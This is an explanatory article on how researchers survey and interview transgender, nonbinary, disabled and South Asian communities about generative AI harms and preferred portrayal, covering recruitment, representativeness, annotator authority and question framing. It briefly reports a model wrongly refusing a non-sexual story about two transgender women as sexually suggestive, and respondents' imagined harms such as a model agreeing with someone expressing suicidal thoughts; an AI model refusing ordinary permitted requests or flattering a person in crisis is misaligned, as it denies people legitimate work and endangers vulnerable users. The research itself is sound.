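# How affected groups are asked about the harms of generative AI and how they want to be portrayed

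## Why researchers ask the people a model depicts

Generative AI models often depict people in the pictures and text they produce. Affected groups are people who share an identity that a model depicts or describes, whether or not they ever use the model. Researchers survey and interview members of these groups, or bring them together in workshops, to learn what they think of the depictions, which harms they expect from a model and how they want it to portray them. Drawing out views through structured questions or discussion is called elicitation. Much of this research involves transgender and nonbinary people, disabled people and South Asian communities.

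ChatGPT at first failed to depict Jessica Smith accurately. Smith swam for Australia at the Paralympics, and her left arm ends below the elbow. In the summer of 2025 she wanted a better headshot, so she gave ChatGPT a full-length photograph and described the arm precisely, Rufo (2025) reported for BBC News in *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases*. ChatGPT kept returning a woman with two arms, or one with a prosthetic. Months later, after press coverage and reported updates to the model, it drew her correctly, according to Digital Watch's *A Paralympian's fight to be seen by AI*.

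Even if a model can depict disabled people accurately on request, its developer must still decide what it shows when nobody specifies. In *When AI Erased My Disability*, an essay for TIME, Smith asks for pictures that include wheelchairs, prostheses and other visible signs of disability without anyone having to request them. Another disabled person might want something else, and a developer has to pick some rule. Companies have not agreed on one. In tests described in Tech Times UK's *I Don't Know Who That Person Is* (2026), BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, a term that covers scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, and told the tools to make the person "normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences at the first attempt, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini also refused on a second photograph. One instruction can't establish how the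 tools behave in general. The question behind the research is who should choose the rule, and on what evidence.

### How models come to portray people

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and it learns which visual features tend to go with which words. A large language model (LLM) produces text in reply to a prompt, and its training begins with predicting the next word across a vast amount of writing. Neither process has a step where anyone specifies how a nonbinary person or a wheelchair user should appear. The portrayal depends on what photographers and writers put online, and how often. Developers then adjust the result with further training and with safeguards, which are rules or filters that block, change or label output.

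Models are more likely to reproduce common patterns in their training material than rare ones, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 nonbinary people with some knowledge of AI. Respondents said that web text seldom mentions nonbinary people and is often negative when it does. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders write much of the online material about transgender and nonbinary people, and that some of these writers are misinformed and some are openly hostile.

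Captions introduce a subtler distortion. People rarely use the word "cisgender" to caption a photograph of a cisgender woman, one whose gender matches the sex assigned to her at birth. *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) points out that a model therefore learns the word "woman" almost entirely from pictures of cisgender women. It presumably learns "transgender woman" from whatever pictures have that label, including pornography.

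Their tests of three models from 2022, all since replaced, fit that account. Annotators labelled 984 images. Real or implied nudity appeared in 12% of those for prompts with trans terms and 14% of those for Two-spirit, an identity term that Indigenous people in North America use. Both rates were significantly higher than for prompts such as "a woman" that left the matter unstated. But prompts with the word "cisgender" also produced nudity 8% of the time, and the researchers suspect that the fragment "gender" was partly responsible. Some of the effect may therefore come from the vocabulary and not from how the web depicts the group. (The study's own term for the people it concerns is "non-cisgender", which covers everyone who does not identify as a cisgender man or a cisgender woman.)

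### Kinds of harm

Researchers commonly sort such results by a distinction from 2017, which Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues applied to research on language systems in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020). Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as credit or a job. In one example from the survey by Dev and colleagues, a language model denies an insurance claim because the diagnosis seems not to match the patient's gender or pronouns. Respondents were describing a harm they expected a system to cause, not one they had experienced.

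A system causes representational harm when it shows a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or leaves it out. One example is the excess of nudity in pictures of transgender people. Such harm may not lead to anyone losing a job or an insurance payment, but for a long time researchers tended to justify studying it by pointing to later losses of that kind. Blodgett and colleagues argue that this justification is unnecessary because language is one of the ways societies rank groups, so a system that repeats a degrading portrayal does harm even if no measurable loss follows.

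Erasure is a form of representational harm in which a model's output systematically omits or under-represents a group. Dev and colleagues give the example of Genderify, a service that claimed to identify a person's gender from a name, email address or username. It classified everyone as male or female, so nonbinary people could not appear in its results. Safeguards can also cause erasure. When Ungless and colleagues asked a model for a story about two transgender women, they were refused on the ground that the output would be sexually suggestive, although they had asked for nothing sexual.

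Dev and colleagues also hypothesize, though they did not measure it, that erasure reinforces itself. A model trained on text that mentions only two genders writes as if there were only two. Readers take its output as authoritative, some of them write the same way, and their writing becomes training data for the next model.

Stereotyping means applying a fixed generalisation to the members of a group, whether or not it is insulting. Ungless and colleagues asked a model for five storylines for a play about a transgender person called Alex, and all five concerned Alex's identity. When they left out the word "transgender", none of the plots focused on identity. Any one of the five plots about identity might be good on its own. Researchers can guess whether five out of five amounts to a harm, or they can ask transgender people.

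### The complaint about researchers' intuitions

For years researchers mostly guessed at how language systems harm people. Blodgett and colleagues read the 146 papers they could find, up to May 2020, on "bias" in these systems. About a third gave no apparent ethical reason for concern and often treated bias as a matter of system performance. Another 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. Papers also used "racial bias" for different problems. In some, a model's internal representation placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words. In others, software rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. The first problem concerns people mentioned in a text, and the second concerns people who write. Methods often didn't match aims either. While 21% of the papers cited allocative harm as a motivation, only four proposed a way to measure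 or reduce it.

In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) examined 90 bias tests that prompt a language model and score its output. One test used a sentence stating that people from a certain country are pirates, with the country left blank. The more a model favoured some countries, such as Somalia, over others, such as Austria, the more biased it was judged to be. This assumes that a good model would treat all countries alike, even though Austria has no coast. Another standard would require the gap between Somalia and Austria to be the same for "pirates" as for a neutral word like "seamen". Either standard might be defensible, but the test's designers adopted one without arguing for it.

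Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could not tell what bias was under study in 11% of the tests, and in 22% they could not tell what a good result would have looked like. In 66%, the prompts came from the paper's own authors or those of an earlier paper, and people outside the research team rarely checked them. Judging whether a paper is clear is partly subjective, and a single reader coded most of these papers, though the readers tried to be generous. The 22% figure matters most here because a test with no stated idea of good behaviour doesn't show developers what to aim for.

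The researchers' intuitions may have been right. The complaint is that deciding which portrayals are harmful is a value judgement, that technical training gives no special authority to make it, and that an unstated judgement is hard to dispute. Consulting affected people is only part of the remedy that Blodgett and colleagues propose. They also want researchers to explain why a system's behaviour is harmful and to whom, and to draw on what linguists and sociologists know about language and social rank. They recommend building the work around the experience of the people a system affects, and questioning who holds the power to decide, including the power to decide that a system should not exist.

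### Where the alternative came from

Ungless and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were inspired by a long-standing slogan of disability activists, "nothing about us without us". They first did an informal audit, typing gender terms into an early image generator and noting what looked offensive. They then surveyed and interviewed people from the group depicted to get past their own preconceptions.

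The methods draw more on participatory design, which grew out of labour organising in workplaces. In ordinary user-centred design, designers ask users about their needs at the start and have them try the product later. Participatory design was meant to even out the power between designers and the people who would live with the result, so the two groups meet in workshops to tell stories, play roles and build prototypes together. The methods also draw on social choice theory and theories of deliberation. In social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences, participants typically rank options that experts have drawn up in advance. Theorists of deliberation object that people change their minds when they hear new arguments, which a one-off ranking cannot capture. Researchers face much the same trade-off when they choose between a questionnaire and a workshop.

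### How much say participants get

"Participation" can mean very different amounts of influence. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four modes, building on earlier scales such as Arnstein's ladder of civic participation, whose top rung is full citizen control. A project consults people when it collects their preferences, for instance by asking them to rank ready-made options. It includes them when they can debate those options, and collaborates with them when they help create the options. People own a project when they shape both the outcome and the procedure, including the research questions and methods.

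Delgado and colleagues then sorted 80 published AI projects that described themselves as participatory. Nearly all sat towards the consulting end:

- In 74 of the 80, the project leads chose who took part.
- Only 8 involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose.
- Of the 68 that elicited preferences or values, through surveys, interviews, role-play and the like, 57 did so once and never went back.
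- None let participants reject AI as the solution, though this follows partly from the selection, since every paper in the set was about building an AI system.

Most of these systems made predictions or recommendations, so the counts describe the field's general practice rather than research on portrayal. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership. They interviewed 12 of the researchers involved, who described short deadlines, tight budgets and managers with other priorities. One admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that token participation can itself do damage.

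In research on portrayal, too, many studies that call themselves community-centred are led by researchers rather than by a community organisation, including the three studies of transgender and nonbinary people cited above. University researchers ran the 2021 and 2023 surveys. The 2025 study came from the University of Edinburgh and Google, which builds the kind of model under study. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, its survey was consultation. Its workshops came closer to collaboration, because participants drew up their own classifications of harm, but the researchers merged these into the final version. Eddie Ungless led the 2023 and 2025 studies and co-led the 2023 critique of bias tests, while Sunipa Dev led the 2021 survey and worked on the 2025 study. The critique and the proposed remedy are therefore not independent of each other.

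Some of these researchers, including Ungless, belong to the group they study. Ungless conducted the 2023 interviews partly for that reason, and one interviewee remarked that a cisgender interviewer's perspective would have influenced the research. People probably speak more frankly to an interviewer who shares their identity, but this doesn't give the group control over the research or guarantee that its members agree with the researchers. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that they began the 2023 project worried about misrepresentation and that not all their respondents shared this worry.

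A full study usually starts with scoping, in which researchers read earlier work, try prompts on existing models and draft a list of possible harms. They then survey people from the group (120 in the 2025 study) and explore the subject in depth with a smaller number (20 in that study) through workshops or interviews. They sort the responses into a taxonomy, an organised list of harms with examples of the model behaviour behind each. Finally, they use the taxonomy to derive heuristics, rules of thumb for checking whether a given model behaves in those ways.

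## Choosing who speaks for a community

Researchers who want to survey a small or stigmatised group rarely have a list of its members to sample from, and every other way of finding participants reaches some people more easily than others. Researchers also have to judge how much a few dozen participants, or even one, may decide for the rest of the group.

### Ways of finding people

The cheapest method is an open call. Dev and colleagues sent out their 2021 survey on social media and through mailing lists at universities and other organisations. They offered no money, and 19 people replied. All but two identified as white, none was Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and 12 lived in the United States. Ungless and colleagues also recruited through social media in 2023, as well as through Queer in AI, a community group for queer people in the field. Their 35 survey respondents were also unpaid, and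 about 30 were white.

An open call reaches people who follow the accounts that post it, and those who reply are likely to have a strong interest in the subject and time to spare. Dev and colleagues accept that their sample limits the conclusions it supports. They mainly wanted to test whether the questionnaire worked.

Researchers with a budget can set quotas, or minimum shares for particular groups. For the 2025 study, Ungless and colleagues hired a recruiter, Dope Labs, and required at least 25% trans women, 25% trans men, 25% nonbinary people and 40% people who were not white. They also aimed for 21% aged 45 or over, a spread across US regions, and varied levels of experience with AI and trust in it. They based the quotas on the US Transgender Survey. People also choose whether to take that survey, so the quotas may have copied some of its imbalances.

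Quotas balance only the traits that researchers choose to count. Ungless and colleagues set no quota for disability, and would not have known that about half their respondents were disabled if they hadn't asked. They fell short on age, with 19 of 110 respondents (about 17%) aged 45 or over. They also counted race, age and gender separately, so a reader can't tell how many respondents were, for example, both Black and 45 or over.

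Commercial survey panels are another paid option. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that reported large public surveys about AI. Eleven used a market research agency, and eight used online platforms such as crowdsourcing sites, where people complete small tasks for a fee. Online recruitment tends to miss people who lack reliable internet access, or the skills or physical ability to use such sites. Critics have also found careless and dishonest answers on these panels, especially from very experienced survey takers.

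Tahaei and colleagues ran a pilot with 300 people from one platform. They discarded 12 responses that appeared to be copied from the internet or written by AI. Including AI-written responses would be an especially bad error in research on portrayal, because a model's account of a group would be recorded as the group's own view.

Researchers can recruit people who are hard to reach by asking each participant to suggest others, which is called snowball sampling. A chain of referrals can bring in people who would ignore a stranger's advertisement, but it depends on friendships. People with many contacts in the group will probably be suggested repeatedly, while someone who is isolated or has told nobody about their identity may never be suggested. Starting several chains in unconnected places should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

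Recruiting through the researchers' own contacts has a similar drawback. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held online workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with current and former residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The team included members of each community and recruited through those members' networks. It held every session in English, which presumably kept out many people in both states.

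Finally, researchers can work through advocacy organisations. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, worked for three months with three of them: a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, a Kenyan organisation for people of short stature, and a US organisation for people with dwarfism. Each ran its own consultation. The first reached blind farmers and schoolchildren, whom an online call would probably have missed. But an organisation mostly reaches people it already knows, and the researchers found all three through contacts at Microsoft, with help from an international charity.

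| Study | Participants | Recruitment | Pay | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev and colleagues, 2021 | 19 survey respondents | Social media, mailing lists | None | 17 white; none Black, Indigenous or Latinx; all familiar with AI |
| Ungless and colleagues, 2023 | 35 survey respondents | Social media, Queer in AI | None | About 30 white; all familiar with AI |
| Ungless and colleagues, 2025 (survey) | 120 in the main text; 110 and 104 in the appendix | Recruiter, with quotas | $55 | US only; too few people aged 45 or over |
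| Ungless and colleagues, 2025 (workshops) | 20 experts | Recruiter | $750 for three hours | North America only; 15 of the 20 under 35 |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2026 | 10 people in the UK, 9 from Tamil Nadu, 8 from Kerala | Researchers' networks | £75 in the UK, 500 rupees in India | English only |
| Thieme and colleagues, 2026 | 3 organisations, each with a project lead | Microsoft contacts and a charity | Contract with each organisation | Each consultation missed some groups, such as rural or older members |

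For their 2025 survey, Ungless and colleagues report 120 respondents in the main text, but in the appendix they report that 110 people completed the first part and 104 completed the second. Some people may have started the survey and dropped out. The percentages are based on the lower figures, so those are the ones to use.

For the workshops, Ungless and colleagues wanted transgender or nonbinary people who also worked in advocacy, research or services for the community. They made a particular effort to recruit people of colour, Indigenous people and disabled people, and only 6 of the 20 experts identified exclusively as white. But the experts used AI more than the survey respondents did, with 14 of the 20 using language models regularly or almost daily, compared with 41 of the 110 respondents.

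Pay affects who can afford to take part, and a fair rate is hard to set across countries. Tahaei and colleagues point out that $10 an hour is not the same compensation in the US as in Chile, which is a reason to use local rates. Still, the pay gap in the study by Johnson and colleagues is wide, since 500 rupees was worth less than £5 at the time.

### Claims to be representative

Fourteen of the 44 papers in the review by Tahaei and colleagues claimed a representative sample. The papers used the word "representative" inconsistently, and the reviewers thought this created an "illusion of representation". Even a sample that matches the national population can be unreliable for a minority within it. Tahaei and colleagues cite nationally representative UK surveys of tobacco use, in which one set of results put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another put it at 6%. The results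 for the majority population showed no such discrepancy.

Analysts often try to correct a sample by weighting it, which means counting the answers of under-represented people more heavily. Weighting works only if the people who answered resemble the people who didn't. Tahaei and colleagues urge caution about this for marginalised groups. Researchers have exploited some of these groups in the past, and discriminatory questions may put their members off taking part. Pre-testing might catch such questions, but 38 of the 44 papers did not report testing their materials before collecting data.

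The review covered large surveys, with a median of 607 participants, so not all of its criticisms apply to small studies of one community. Dev and colleagues make very limited claims about their 19 respondents. Ungless and colleagues, however, say they set quotas in 2025 to ensure a representative sample. That claim seems too strong for 110 volunteers who came through one recruiter and included too few older people.

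How much an unrepresentative sample matters depends on what researchers do with the answers. If one respondent describes a plausible harm that the researchers had missed, it belongs on their list, whoever else is in the sample. But if a developer wants to know what share of transgender and nonbinary people would like a model to refuse a certain kind of request, a shortage of older respondents could make the estimate too high or too low, and nobody could tell which.

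### Requiring familiarity with AI

Dev and colleagues, in 2021, and Ungless and colleagues, in 2023, accepted only people who already knew something about AI. Someone who has never come across a language model will struggle to say what might go wrong with one unless the researcher gives examples, and examples suggest answers. Dev and colleagues wanted respondents to identify harmful uses without such hints. They planned their survey as the first in a series, starting with nonbinary people who build AI and know its effects. Ungless and colleagues followed the same approach to recruitment, hoping that people who understood machine learning would foresee problems that others might not.

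The requirement that respondents be familiar with AI was also practical, because in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, few people outside the field had knowingly used a language model. Some of Dev and colleagues' respondents knew about AI from books or social media, so "familiar" did not have to mean expert.

Requiring participants to work on AI leaves out most of the people whom a model can affect. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that they narrowed their survey to people of a particular socioeconomic status, ethnicity and fluency in English. The requirement probably also affects the answers, because people who work on AI have often read the same papers as the researchers and may name harms that researchers already study. A transgender person who works in a housing charity might think of other harms.

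Ungless and colleagues' 2025 survey did not require respondents to be familiar with language models already. Of the 110 people in its first part, 24 were not aware of ever having used one, and 9 said that the study's short explanation of the technology was entirely new to them. Only 12 rated their knowledge as proficient or expert. The researchers gave respondents an illustrated introduction, a chatbot to try, and examples of harms that stayed hidden unless a respondent opened them. People who opened the examples may well have taken ideas from them. That seems a smaller problem than excluding everyone who needed an explanation, at least in a study that could afford to write one and pay people for the time spent reading it.

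### Who may decide for everyone else

Once researchers have found participants, they need some account of why those people's answers should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers one for annotation, the work of labelling or rating a model's output. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on such ratings.) Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

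- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' own judgement about what the output should be.
- **Evidence:** annotators supply independent information about some fact, which may be a moral or social one.
- **Authority:** annotators have a right of their own to determine the output, as representatives of a wider population.

The six people who labelled images for Ungless and colleagues in 2023 did little more than record whether each picture contained features the researchers had chosen, such as nudity or a flag. Members of an affected group usually do more than this, and then it matters whether they are giving evidence or exercising authority. A witness can be mistaken about whether a picture shows a working Braille device, so it is useful to ask a second one. But whether pictures of blind Kenyans should include villages is largely a matter of choice, and being well informed doesn't by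 itself entitle someone to make that choice for others.

Johnson and colleagues treated each participant as an expert in their own experience, and explicitly not as a representative of a population. They asked what made a picture of a particular object, such as a guide cane or Kerala's Kasavu saree, good or bad. Much of what they collected was evidence in Coyne's sense. Someone who uses a Braille notetaker can say that it doesn't need a visual display without speaking for all blind people. This approach also suits people who belong to several groups, because they don't have to set aside one identity to represent another.

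Participants gave conflicting judgements on 33% of the workshop images. When Johnson and colleagues turned the discussions into scoring rules, they left out features that participants strongly disputed, and they acknowledge that this was a value-laden choice. One disputed feature was red reflective tape on a guide cane. In the UK, red bands on a white cane conventionally show that the user is deaf as well as blind, so the dispute may have concerned people who belong to both groups. Under the resulting rules, a cane can pass with or without the tape, so nobody relying on them would notice if a model never drew a deafblind person's cane. Although no participant had power over the others in this study, the researchers made the final decisions about the rules.

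Thieme and colleagues wanted the community to have that final say, so they treated each organisation as a proxy for its members. They argue that an organisation has a defined membership and existing ways for members to talk and settle disagreements. Working with one also avoids assuming that a disability by itself gives people a shared identity. Blind people in Kenya and in the United States may use different devices and want to be portrayed differently. The two organisations for people with dwarfism preferred different names for the people they represent.

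However, an organisation's membership does not match the group of people a model depicts. The US organisation charges for membership, and its members are mainly families, including many people of average height. A parent and a child with dwarfism could easily want different pictures. Thieme and colleagues count the involvement of supporters as part of how a community decides who belongs to it, and acknowledge that the balance of power between organisations and their members may vary.

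The organisations differed in whom they consulted. The US organisation met 5 board members, and then 18 board members and committee chairs, and its themes for good representation changed little. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments held a full-day workshop with 16 people, and its themes changed a great deal. Three cases aren't enough to show that the choice of people made the difference, since the US organisation may have had better themes to begin with. But office-holders are probably less likely than ordinary members to challenge their organisation's picture of itself. The US consultation also left out the organisation's LGBTQ members and its inclusion director, who might have spoken up for people with more than one marginalised identity.

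The 16 people at the Kenyan workshop were mostly younger adults from Nairobi with formal jobs. Some feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes, but they also recognised that leaving such pictures out would sideline rural members, none of whom attended. The organisation's project lead proposed consulting rural members and holding another workshop if the tension persisted. On later visits, the lead met many blind farmers and added farming to the themes. The lead recalled that at the start "we assumed visually impaired people didn't farm". The visits led the organisation to correct its bias towards urban members, but a less curious lead might have kept to the workshop's opinion.

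*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports further work with the same three organisations. Each organisation designated one community lead to rate AI-generated images on its behalf, and the researchers trained an automatic scorer on those ratings. They justify relying on a single rater per community with Coyne's idea of authority, arguing that the leads earned the standing to speak for their communities through months of consultation. The Kenyan lead did this through the workshop and then through field trips, consulting more than 50 people on the trips. The Kenyan organisation reaches over 3,000 learners.

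The leads have a better claim to authority than most annotators, but it has limits. They volunteered for the role, and their claim rests on designation and consultation, not on a vote. The consultation covered the community's priorities and real photographs. Each lead then worked alone to apply the results to AI-generated images, including kinds of error that members may never have discussed. A lead who has heard about a disagreement can take it into account, but a single score doesn't record it. One person also can't have every combination of identities in the group. If the lead is sighted, or urban, or a man, other members who see a picture differently have no separate rating to show it.

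The researchers checked one lead's consistency by asking them to rate some images again six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers call this moderate, and most of the differences were a single point on a five-point scale. The check helps estimate how closely an automatic scorer could be expected to match the lead. It provides little evidence of the lead's authority to speak for the community, because it only compares the lead's ratings with each other. Testing that authority would require asking other members, including those the consultation reached least, whether they accept the ratings.

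Coyne mainly recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each. The community leads instead gave every image one overall score, because they had found it hard to judge representation separately from image quality and the researchers did not want to impose dimensions of their own. Those are good reasons, but a single score mixes judgments that can be checked with judgments that depend on the lead's authority to speak for the community. In a picture of a blind pupil at a Braille machine in a Kenyan classroom, for example, any experienced user of the machine could check whether it is shown correctly, and several users could catch one another's mistakes. With separate scores, the lead would need special standing only for the choices that members had discussed, such as whether sighted classmates should be in the picture.

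## Survey questions that ask people to foresee harm

Researchers who survey affected groups ask mostly about anticipated harm, which people expect but have not yet experienced. A new model has had little time to harm anyone, and few members of a small group may have used it for anything connected with their identity. But most people can think of something that might go wrong with a technology if asked. What the researcher asked and what respondents had read or tried beforehand therefore matter a great deal.

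### Asking what could go wrong

Dev and colleagues opened the main part of their 2021 questionnaire by defining representational and allocative harm. They then presented three language tasks to their 19 nonbinary respondents, with a public tool to try for each. The tasks were named entity recognition, coreference resolution and machine translation, for which the tool was Google Translate. Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and labels each one as a person, an organisation and so on. Coreference resolution works out which words refer to the same thing, such as a pronoun and the person it stands for.

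For each task, the researchers first asked whether respondents could think of cases where current software could have an undesirable outcome for nonbinary people. They then asked for examples of representational harm and a rating of its severity, from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives), followed by the same questions about allocative harm. Of the 19 respondents, 16 could think of an undesirable outcome for named entity recognition, 16 for coreference resolution and 17 for translation. The published percentages give an average severity for representational harm of about 3.7 for translation and 2.9 for named entity recognition.

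Because respondents could try the tools, some based their answers on failures they had seen. One respondent looked at two sentences in which Alice Smith plays for a soccer team and "they" scored the most goals. The software linked "they" to the team instead of Smith. The name-finding tool couldn't correctly label a person whose first name was a single letter, and some nonbinary people choose such names. Respondents reasoned from such failures that an employer's CV scanner might reject an application because it found no name, or that a tenant who goes by "they" might have to sign a lease that used "he" or "she".

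Ungless and colleagues adapted this approach to text-to-image models in 2023. Their 35 respondents read a short description of the technology, saw an example of its output, and learned that the researchers were interested in its potential for harm. They then read a passage from OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 2, an image generator, that listed possible commercial uses. The researchers asked whether respondents could think of scenarios where these or other uses could have undesirable outcomes for people like them, and 33 of the 35 said yes.

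Respondents then ticked the uses in which they expected harm from a list. Most chose marketing (33 respondents, 94%), education (32, 91%), art (30, 86%) and research (25, 71%), but only 13 (37%) chose architecture, real estate and design. They rated the severity of the harms at 3.3 on average, on a five-point scale with the same end labels as in 2021. Finally, they described a scenario in their own words.

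The researchers admit a design flaw in the survey, which made the list of uses compulsory even for the two people who had just said that they could think of no harm. One wrote "none" in the box for other uses, the other ticked education, and neither described a scenario. So one of the 32 votes for education came from someone who foresaw no harm. That hardly changes the result, but in a survey with many people who foresee no harm, the same mistake would count a lot of them as worried. Something similar seems to have happened on a small scale in 2021, when questions were optional. Judging by the percentages, 17 people rated the severity of representational harm from named entity recognition, although only 16 had said that it could have an undesirable outcome.

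The written scenarios in 2023 contained many representational harms and very few allocative ones. Respondents thought that generated pictures could reinforce prejudice as well as reflect it, and some expected new and narrow standards of beauty. Several worried about deliberate abuse, such as people using the models to make transphobic propaganda or to produce training data for a system that recognises transgender people. Respondents mentioned deliberate abuse far more often than they explicitly mentioned unintended harm.

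### Separating what happened from what might

Dev and colleagues found that their respondents described both harms they had experienced and harms they imagined, but the questions did not distinguish between the two. The difference matters to developers because an experienced harm shows that some system has behaved badly at least once, while an imagined one might never occur.

In their 2025 survey of 110 transgender and nonbinary people, Ungless and colleagues first introduced language models and asked some background questions. They then asked for general opinions of the technology and, separately, whether respondents had had any negative experiences when using it in connection with transgender or nonbinary topics. Anyone who said yes described what had happened.

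The researchers then asked all respondents to imagine what negative experiences they or other transgender and nonbinary people might have, and then how other people's use of a language model might harm the community. They hid example answers behind a click to avoid limiting people's imaginations, and the chatbot they offered was ChatGPT. A word counter with a maximum of 500 encouraged long answers. The researchers also asked about positive experiences, real and imagined, and randomised whether the positive or negative questions came first.

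Of the 110 respondents, only 13 reported a negative experience, while 66 reported none and 31 were unsure. Ungless and colleagues infer that such experiences are relatively rare, but many respondents had had little opportunity to have one. Only 31 had ever seen a language model produce anything about transgender or nonbinary topics, including output that someone else had requested. If all 13 negative experiences occurred in that group, then about 42% of those who had seen relevant output had one. Most of the 31 who had seen such output agreed that it used the language they preferred, and most also agreed that it contained common misconceptions and stereotypes.

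Respondents were more pessimistic about the future than about the present. When asked about the current impact of language models on the community, 26 chose "net negative" and 6 chose "net positive", while the most common answer was "neither". For the future, 37 chose "net negative" and 15 chose "net positive", increases of 11 and 9.

From the written answers, the researchers added 13 harms to the list they had drawn up themselves. (It is a coincidence that 13 people reported a bad experience.) Some of the additions would be hard to find by typing prompts into a model for an afternoon:

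- A model might use outdated criteria to help someone work out whether they are transgender.
- It might respond agreeably to a person who expresses suicidal thoughts.
- It might present its developers' political opinions as fact, so that a right-wing developer's model would give the answers that developer wanted.

The 13 harms were new to the researchers' list, but not necessarily to the field. They included misgendering, which means referring to someone as a gender they are not, and respondents in 2021 had already raised it for all three language tasks. The answers also did not fully separate imagined harms from experienced ones. One person whose answer contributed to the 13 wrote that they had seen a model discuss transgender people as a topic for debate.

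Even so, the survey shows that asking people to imagine harm is useful, because 97 of the 110 respondents would have had nothing to describe if the researchers had asked only about experience.

### How the question steers the answer

Ungless and colleagues concede that the framing of their 2023 survey could have primed respondents to agree that harm was likely, but argue that respondents were willing to reject this premise. Only two of the 35 did so, which is thin support. The variation across uses is better evidence, because 33 people expected harm in marketing and only 13 in architecture, so most can't have ticked every box.

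Dev and colleagues took more care, deliberately asking which harms could occur without implying that any were likely. But their published questionnaire introduces machine translation with the remark that such systems may impose the wrong pronouns on people and exclude nonbinary people. If respondents read that remark, it would help explain why they overwhelmingly raised the same problem. Later questions asked for applications that could "exacerbate" nonbinary erasure or transphobia, which assumes that both already exist. The questionnaire also asked "does it cause" representational harm but "can it cause" allocative harm, although a reader might want to compare the answers.

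People tend to name a particular kind of harm when asked for it. Respondents in 2021 gave allocative harms for every task because the researchers asked for them for every task. In 2023 the researchers asked about harm in general, sorted the answers afterwards, and found almost no allocative harms. Part of the difference must come from the technology, since an image generator has less to do with leases and job applications than language software does. The two surveys can't show how much comes from the technology and how much from the question.

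A survey of the general public gives cleaner evidence because it asked the same people different questions about the same use of AI. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited in equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age bands. Participants read about "Tech-X", a fictional system much like the generative AI of the time, and a stronger version from five to ten years in the future. They listed tasks Tech-X could take on and chose the one it would change most. They then described the harm that might come from misusing it for this task and, separately, the harm that might follow if it worked badly.

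The answers differed a lot. Manipulation of people appeared in 12.9% of the answers about misuse and 1% of those about poor performance. Physical harm appeared in 12.9% and 23.7%. A questionnaire that asked only what might go wrong would probably have collected some unknown mixture of the two. (Human readers coded about a quarter of the answers and GPT-4 the rest, with moderate to substantial agreement between them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

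Examples in a question also influence the answers, though they don't limit them completely. When Dev and colleagues asked in which areas of life language models might do harm, they offered healthcare, social media, public administration and high-tech devices as examples. The researchers grouped the answers under nine headings. Six of these, including policing, hiring and education, were not among the examples. The 2023 tick list produced far fewer new answers, with only two respondents naming a further area of concern. A list is easier to answer and to count, but the answers mostly stay within the categories it provides. This list came from OpenAI's documentation, so respondents were judging uses that a developer had thought of.

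Hiding the examples until respondents choose to open them, as Ungless and colleagues did in 2025, looks like a reasonable compromise, because people can write down their own ideas first and still get help if they are stuck. The embedded chatbot steers people less obviously. It shows them one company's model as it was that week, and a respondent who gets three polite answers might conclude that there is little to worry about. Randomising the order of good and bad experiences spreads order effects evenly over the sample, though the first topic can still influence answers about the second.

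### Asking what would be lost

Mun and colleagues also asked participants to imagine that nobody ever developed their chosen use, or that a government banned it, and to describe the harms and benefits that would follow. Surveys of affected groups tend to leave this question out. At the end, participants judged whether developers should go ahead with the use.

Only 1.7% of respondents could think of no harm from developing the use if it were misused, and only 3.7% if it performed poorly. But 16.6% wrote that not developing it would cause no harm. The researchers had worded all these questions in a similar way that presupposed some harm, so people can evidently reject that assumption when they disagree with it. This makes the 2023 result of 33 out of 35 somewhat more credible.

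Nearly all participants foresaw harm from a use, but 83% of participants still concluded that developers should go ahead with it. A respondent who names a harm may want the use banned, fixed or left alone, and a count of people who foresee harm doesn't show which.

Participants' final judgement depended more on the harms and benefits they expected if a use was not developed than on those they expected if it was. They favoured a use more when they saw more harm in not developing it, and opposed it more when they saw more benefit in not developing it. Mun and colleagues conclude that asking what would happen if a use is not developed gives a deeper understanding of people's opinions. However, the answers may partly reflect a general attitude to the technology. More than half of those who opposed their chosen use also thought that Tech-X should not exist at all, compared with about 14% of all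 participants. The final question, at least in the paper's summary of it, also mentioned the harms of not developing the use but not the benefits, which might have led some participants to answer yes.

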